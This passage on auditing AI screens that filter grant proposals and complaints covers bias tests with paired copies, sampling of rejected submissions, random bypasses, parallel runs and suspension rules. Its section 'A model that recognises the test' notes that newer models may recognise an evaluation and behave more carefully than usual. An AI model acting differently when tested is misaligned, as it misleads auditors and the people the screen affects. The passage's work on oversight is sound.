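Thorne and colleagues planted flaws in grant proposals, using comments from four experienced reviewers to choose what to damage. This is a good way to keep such cases realistic. Still, while some flaws resembled plausible mistakes, others were extreme, and the researchers advise treating their detection rates as upper limits. A planted report written by safety staff may also be clearer than one from a frightened patient, so it's safer to adapt real reports that people almost overlooked. In a live system, the office must also keep a private list of the planted reports so that nobody investigates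 them as real or counts them in safety statistics.

### Checking that the test works

When a test finds no bias, the auditor should check that the test could have detected it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with an instruction to give weight to linguistic style, which they tested on 126 papers.

Four of the six models now showed a significant preference for native English, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.3 to 1) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (2.2 to 1). Qwen's preference of 1.7 to 1 wasn't significant, and GLM showed none. The researchers conclude that their method can detect bias, and the results for the four models support this well. For Qwen and GLM, the earlier finding of no clear preference is less reassuring, because those models may have ignored the instruction or the test may not have been sensitive enough to show its effect.

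An auditor can also create a bias of known size by subtracting, say, 0.3 points from the hedged versions' scores and rerunning the analysis. This needs no new model runs and shows whether the sample is large enough to detect a bias of that size, though it doesn't test the quality of the rewrites. To check for false positives, the auditor can compare identical copies. If more than about 5% of these comparisons come out significant, something is wrong with the analysis.

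### A model that recognises the test

*Computer says 'no'* noted in 2023 that researchers could show ChatGPT similar applicants without worrying that it would detect the experiment, and counted this as an advantage. This is less safe to assume with newer models, which might recognise a familiar test and take more care than usual. Artificial cases make a test easier to recognise, and Arcuschin and colleagues' software occasionally produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

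Unrealistic tests can give misleading results even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer and job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

The best protection is to make the test look like ordinary work, with real submissions, the usual prompt and only one version in each conversation. But if an auditor sends both copies to a live system that closes duplicates, as HackerOne's does, the second copy will fail for a reason unrelated to its wording. The auditor can avoid this by using a separate installation of the same screen that has no record of the first copy.

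### Results that expire

Gao and colleagues' results show how quickly a finding can become outdated. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured those with Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no significant difference. An employer who gave Black applicants a bonus to correct for GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias, and kept it after switching to GPT-4o mini, would have made the newer model's bias worse.

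Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. An institution should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt or threshold, and before the new version affects anyone. Reusing most of the pairs makes this inexpensive and lets the institution compare the old and new screens on the same texts. It should keep the pairs private, so that they don't end up in a future model's training data, and replace some each year as submissions change.

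## Auditing a running screen by sampling what it rejects

A paired-copy test shows whether wording or identity changes a screen's decisions, but not how many good submissions the screen holds back. To find that out, people have to read some of the submissions it rejects.

### Why a screen's own records mislead

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 submissions, and each office's screen holds back 500.

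| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Good submissions let through | 50 | 50 |
| Good submissions held back | 5 | 50 |
| Recall | 91% | 50% |

Staff in each office read 500 submissions and find 50 good ones, so the two offices' records look identical. Nobody in either office knows the figures in the second row of the table.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant would have come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes depend on the judge's choices. Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many ill patients the first examination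 missed.

The problem also distorts comparisons between an old screen and a new one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes software that a lender wanted to test on past loan decisions. The lender could use repayment records to check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it would have approved a loan that they refused, because that loan was never made. Similarly, an old screen has let through every good submission that its institution knows about, so its recall on the institution's records is 100%. A new screen can at best match that, even if it would let through many good submissions that the old one rejected.

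Statistical corrections often don't solve this. If few handwritten complaints got through, an analyst can count each of them more heavily, but no weighting can recover reports of a new pump fault if the screen held back all of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges, since a lenient judge's cases reveal more outcomes than a strict judge's. A screen that applies one threshold to everybody has no such differences in leniency to use.

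### Reading a sample of the rejected set

Lawyers in the United States have a method for auditing this kind of screen. In a large lawsuit, each side must search its files for relevant documents, often with software that rejects most of the files. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the searches had found about 20%.

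The remedy is an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In a patent case about neck-worn fans, summarised by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiff had to redo part of its search and run such a test. Researchers compiling systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, use software to sort thousands of abstracts and can check it the same way.

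For a screen, the test could work as follows.

1. Write down the lowest acceptable recall, the sample size and what will happen if the screen fails.
2. List everything the screen held back in a fixed period, and let a random number generator choose the sample.
3. Remove the model's scores and mix in some submissions that passed, so that readers can't guess the verdicts.
4. Have qualified people judge each submission by the usual criteria.
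5. Show them the screen's verdicts, let them reconsider any disagreements and log every change.
6. Scale the result up to the whole rejected set and calculate recall.
7. Send any good submissions in the sample to the overseer.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the second look in step 5 because readers make mistakes too. But screeners at MIT Solve tended to follow a model's recommendations once they saw them, so an auditor should report results from both before and after the second look.

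If G is the number of good submissions that passed, R the size of the rejected set and e the elusion, then

Recall = G ÷ (G + e × R).

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, software selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and 55,000 of those selected are relevant. Elusion is only 5%, but 5% of the 900,000 discarded documents is 45,000 relevant documents missed, so recall is 55%.

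### When the sample contains no good submissions

Suppose an auditor at one of the two offices reads 60 of the 500 rejected submissions and finds no good ones. If the true elusion were e, the chance of finding none would be (1 − e)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when e is 4.9%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than 4.9%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

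But 4.9% of 500 is about 24 submissions. If 50 good submissions passed the screen, recall could be as low as 50 ÷ 74.4, or 67%. (The exact calculation for a set this small gives 22 missed submissions and 69%.) An office could truthfully announce "we checked and found no errors" while its screen was rejecting about a third of the good submissions. To show that recall is at least 90%, the auditor would have to read about 200 of the 500 and find no good ones.

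Small samples work much better for exposing a bad screen. In Nagarajappa and colleagues' study, the language model held back 715 proposals, 175 of which the committee wanted. A random sample of 60 would have contained about 15 of these. An auditor would have used that count to estimate recall at 45%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 58%. The funder would have known after a few days of reading that the screen was unusable.

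### Rare good submissions need large samples

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that the sample size needed to estimate recall with a given precision is inversely proportional to the share of relevant items. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall with a margin of error of five percentage points requires a sample containing 385 *relevant* documents, though lawyers often say that 385 documents in total are enough.

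Showing only that recall is above some minimum takes less reading. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) developed sampling rules with valid statistical guarantees for meeting a recall target. If a random sample of all submissions contains 14 good ones and the screen let all 14 through, the auditor can be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, because a screen with 80% recall would let all 14 through just 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The table shows roughly how many submissions people would have to read for each goal.

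| Share of submissions that are good | To estimate recall within 5 points | To show recall of at least 80%, if the screen misses none in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 | 140 |
| 2% | 19,250 | 700 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 1,400 |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | 28,000 |

The last row matches the regulator with 50 serious reports among 100,000. That regulator could not estimate its screen's recall to within five percentage points from one year's reports.

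Even a large sample of rejected documents can leave recall uncertain. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, which puts recall at 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact although it was also estimated from a sample.

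### Sampling borderline cases at a higher rate

An auditor can learn more from the same amount of reading by using the model's scores to choose what to read. Suppose a screen rejects 10,000 submissions, of which 2,000 scored just below the threshold and 8,000 much lower. The auditor reads 500 from each group.

| | Borderline | Low-scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
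| Read | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Good ones found | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Submissions that each one read stands for | 4 | 16 | |
| Estimated good ones held back | 60 | 16 | 76 |

Without the weights, the auditor would infer from 16 good submissions in 1,000 that 1.6% of the rejected set is good, and would estimate 160 losses, about twice the right number.

If the true numbers are 60 and 20, this design has a standard error of about 22 submissions. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 27 and would find only about eight good submissions, about half as many as the weighted design. It would need to include about 1,430 submissions to match the weighted design's standard error.

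The low-scored group is worth sampling even though little turns up there, because it is where a model puts submissions it badly misunderstands. Even if the auditor found none of these in 500 readings, the group could still contain up to 48. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows the risk of checking only the cases a model is unsure about. It tested ways to estimate spending totals from administrative texts, with a model labelling the texts it was confident about and people reading some of the rest. The margin of error covered only the part that people sampled. In 3 of 30 trials at one setting, the model labelled every text itself, so people read none and the margin of error was zero, regardless of any mistakes the model had made.

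### Good submissions that people lose later

An elusion test samples only what the screen discarded, so it won't detect a complaint that the screen let through and a clerk wrongly closed.

Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, collects evidence on this in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two checks on one document review. An elusion sample contained no relevant documents, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, put recall at 64%. Human reviewers had wrongly discarded many documents that the software showed them. Judges in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices have refused to accept elusion samples on their own.

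Plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests of what the other side hands over, so Forrest has an interest in this conclusion. But *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* also recommends one random sample across everything, and three of the five people who wrote it work for Relativity, which sells review software. A complaints office should therefore draw its sample from the reports it acted on, the reports its staff closed and the reports its screen held back. Losses compound across stages. As ACEDS points out, a stage with 50% recall followed by one with 70% gives an overall recall of only 35%.

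### A random bypass

An institution can also build the sampling into its daily work. With a random bypass, a computer randomly selects a fixed share of the submissions that the screen would otherwise hold back and sends them to human readers together with those that passed.

1. Choose a bypass rate, such as 5%, or different rates for borderline and low-scored submissions.
2. Draw lots before anyone sees the verdict or sends a rejection, and record each submission's chance of selection.
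3. Put the selected submissions in the ordinary queue without marking them.
4. Let the normal process run to the end.
5. Weight each result by the chance that people would read that submission.

The last step uses a standard formula:

Estimated number of good submissions = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if people judged submission i good and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that it reached them. A submission that passed the screen has πᵢ = 1 and counts once. A rejected submission that had a 5% chance of reaching them counts 20 times, because it also stands for 19 others that nobody read.

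Suppose a funder's screen lets through 2,000 proposals, 200 of them good, and holds back 8,000. The bypass sends 400 of the rejected proposals, or one in 20, to reviewers, who find four good ones. The screen has therefore lost an estimated 4 × 20 = 80 good proposals, which puts its estimated recall at 200 ÷ 280, or 71%. Because the estimate is based on only four proposals, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 50% to 90%. It will narrow as each year's sample is added if the screen stays the same.

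*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why random sampling is useful here. Exact estimates require that every kind of case had some chance of being selected and that no unrecorded factor influenced the selection. Otherwise, an analyst can often calculate only a range. Random sampling of rejected inputs meets both conditions, whereas a fixed threshold breaks the first.

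Readers in a bypass make real decisions, so they are more likely to read carefully than people who know they are in an audit. The institution can also follow a bypassed proposal until it wins or loses funding. An institution that retrains its model, as "la Caixa" does, gets real verdicts on proposals the model would have removed.

Some applicants may find it unfair that one rejected proposal gets a second chance by luck while an equally good one doesn't, but without the lottery neither would get one. Funders have also tried choosing some winners by lot, and Stafford (2026), of the Research on Research Institute, points to a catalogue of these trials of partial randomisation. Such a lottery tests a screen only if proposals the screen rejected can enter.

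### A parallel run

In a parallel run, people decide every case while the institution records the model's verdicts and hides them from those people. Afterwards, it counts the submissions that people wanted but the model would have rejected. The count needs no sampling weights, because people judge everything the model would have rejected, and the model can't harm anybody. The 2022 trial at "la Caixa" came close to this design, although two readers also checked the flagged proposals. The reassessment at CRANE that Times Higher Education reports could serve as a parallel run after the fact.

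UKRI's *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment* (2026), which opened in February, is a parallel run in which staff, rather than a model, score applications. UKRI replaces the names of staff and funding calls with codes and shares only the scores with the Research on Research Institute. The institute coordinates the same experiment at several funders to get a larger sample. Stafford says the experiment is recruiting funding schemes that will finish by the end of 2026.

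This trial can provide a benchmark for language models, though it can't measure their recall. A model that rejects more good applications than a programme officer with a spreadsheet would be hard to justify, unless it saved a great deal of staff time. RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes a wider set of UKRI projects that will test AI for desk rejection and reviewing. One of these is probably the Open University project. KMi has access to both funded and unfunded applications, so the team can simulate real panels. The project aimed to deliver its results by October 2026.

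Even a parallel run measures only agreement with people. Suppose people fund 200 of 1,000 proposals, and the model would have let through 500, including 180 of those 200. The funder knows that the model would have rejected 20 funded projects and can see how they turned out. It can't know whether any of the 320 unfunded proposals that the model would have let through would have succeeded. D'Amour explains that the true quality of the model's choices could lie anywhere between what it would be if all 320 failed and what it would be if all succeeded. A method by Ben-Michael and colleagues narrows that range by randomly assigning cases to two groups of human decision-makers, one with AI advice and one without, and combining the outcomes from both.

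A parallel run also saves no reading time while it lasts, and its result applies only to the screen and submissions tested. An institution could sensibly start with a parallel run, then put the screen into use with a permanent bypass.

### Recall for different groups

Overall recall can hide the loss of many good proposals from one group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among the people a system accepted. For example, if half of the proposals that pass the screen from each group are good, reviewers who see only those proposals have no sign that the screen rejected more good proposals from one group.

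| | Experienced applicants | First-time applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | 120 | 30 |
| Good ones among them | 60 | 15 |
| Held back | 400 | 400 |
| Held back and read by the auditor | 100 | 100 |
| Good ones found | 1 | 5 |
| Estimated good ones held back | 4 | 20 |
| Estimated recall | 94% | 43% |

Six finds are few, but they are strong evidence that the screen has lower recall for first-time applicants. If recall were the same for both groups, experienced applicants would account for four-fifths of the good proposals the screen lost, as they do among those that passed. The chance that they would account for at most one of the six is about 0.2%. The estimate for first-time applicants is still imprecise, with an interval from 25% to 70%, so the funder knows it has a problem but not how large it is.

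An auditor can compare pass rates between groups without reading any submissions. The auditor can't tell from those rates whether a difference is justified, but can use them to decide which groups to sample more heavily. For a complaints office, useful groups might include first-time complainants, people writing in a second language and people who hedge a lot.

### Who should do the reading

In a lawsuit, the other side wants to find missing documents and can ask a judge to order a better test. Rejected applicants and complainants have nobody to do this for them. If the team that runs the screen also audited it, the team would have to report its own failures, and a vendor that did so might lose a customer. An ombudsman, a national audit office or an outside expert whom applicants help to choose would have less reason to be lenient. The auditor should also draw the sample, since one picked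 by the operator proves little. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a rule that the person who writes a model's instructions shouldn't also judge the test documents.

Human auditors also miss things. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, one study found that human assessors overlooked between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. If an auditor recognises only 70% of good submissions, finding none in 60 is compatible with about 35 missed submissions instead of 24, and recall could be as low as 59%. Wrongly approving bad submissions matters more when good ones are rare. If a sample of 1,000 contains eight good submissions and the auditor wrongly approves 2% of the rest, the auditor will count about 28 as good. A second person should therefore check every submission the auditor considers good.

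There is therefore a case for using a second model as the auditor, but it will overstate the screen's recall if it shares the screen's errors. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in a study by Omrani and colleagues, a generative AI system found 96% of relevant documents and human reviewers found about 55%. In the earlier example of correlated errors, however, the first model lost 20 of 100 good proposals, and the second recovered only eight of those. An audit using the second model would put the screen's recall at 80 ÷ 88, or 91%, when it is actually 80%.

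A second screening method is more useful for choosing which rejected proposals people read. In Nagarajappa and colleagues' data, the language model rejected 715 proposals. Keyword matching would have let through 220 of them and rejected the other 495. Keyword matching missed only 68 wanted proposals in total, so at least 107 of the 175 that the language model missed must have been among the 220. That is nearly half of the 220, compared with at most 14% of the 495. An auditor who read more of the proposals on which the methods disagreed would have found the missed ones quickly, and could have weighted the results to keep the estimate accurate.

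### Records, and when to suspend the screen

Nobody can audit a submission that the institution has deleted or a decision that it can't reconstruct. For each submission, it should keep

- the text as the person sent it
- the model version, prompt and threshold
- every score, including those from repeated runs
- the probability that people would read it, and whether they did
- each reader's judgement before and after seeing the verdict
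- the final outcome.

These files contain personal information and sometimes accusations, so only the auditors should be able to connect names with texts. A complaints office also shouldn't delete rejected reports until the audit for that period is complete.

The institution should decide in advance which results will stop the screen, because a bad one is easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose an office reads 60 of every 500 rejected submissions and suspends the screen if three or more are good. If 50 good submissions are among those that passed, the rule works as follows:

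| Good submissions held back | Recall | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 1% |
| 25 | 67% | 60% |
| 50 | 50% | 96% |

The rule would reliably stop a terrible screen, but a single audit would miss a poor one 40% of the time. Monthly audits would soon catch the poor screen, but they would also give a good screen about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm each year. That is acceptable if suspension only means a few weeks of extra reading.

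As with paired-copy tests, a change to the screen calls for a new audit even if the last one went well. Ahmadia and colleagues give a change in the kind of documents as another reason. A complaints office could also audit again after a sudden change in the share of reports that pass, or after an accident that someone had warned about in vain. For reports of serious danger, one missed warning may be enough to suspend the screen.

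During a suspension, staff should reopen the submissions that the screen has rejected since the last good audit. If they can't read them all, they could lower the threshold and choose randomly among the rest.

### What an audit costs

If a full reading takes two hours, a screen that holds back 500 proposals saves 1,000 hours. Reading 60 of them takes 120 hours, or 12% of the saving, and twice that if two people read each one. A 5% bypass takes 50 hours. This time is modest compared with the harm a screen with 50% recall would do. UKRI asks staff in its shadow experiment how many hours they spent on it, so funders may soon have real figures.

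Auditing takes much more reading when warnings are rare. At five minutes each, the 28,000 readings in the earlier table would take about 2,300 hours, which could be a large part of the time the screen saves. A higher recall target also requires more reading. To support a claim of 95% recall, the sample must contain 59 good submissions, all of which passed the screen, compared with 14 for a claim of 80%. A regulator without the staff time for this could plant test reports and read a smaller sample weighted heavily towards borderline cases, but it shouldn't then claim to know the screen's recall.

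### Research that never reaches the screen

Rejection itself changes what people achieve, so a funder can't reliably audit its screen by the cheaper method of checking what rejected applicants achieved later. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a Dutch study in which Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared early-career applicants just above and just below a funding threshold. The two groups had almost the same review scores, but the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. A screen's rejections could therefore seem justified years later because the screen had discouraged good researchers.

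Some good research is missing from the rejected set because no one ever applied to do it. Trattner and LaRosa give the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset or partner. University staff often set such ideas aside before the application stage. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work could resolve.

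When a funder limits applications, more of the selection happens where the funder can't see it. Salmon reports that one UKRI scheme for doctoral training let each research organisation lead only one application, so universities had to choose among their own researchers first. According to a 2023 UKRI-commissioned review of peer review, institutions may have less experience with such choices and make worse ones. Even if UKRI read every proposal its own screen rejected, it would learn nothing about the proposals universities had turned down, unless universities kept records of them and let an auditor read some.
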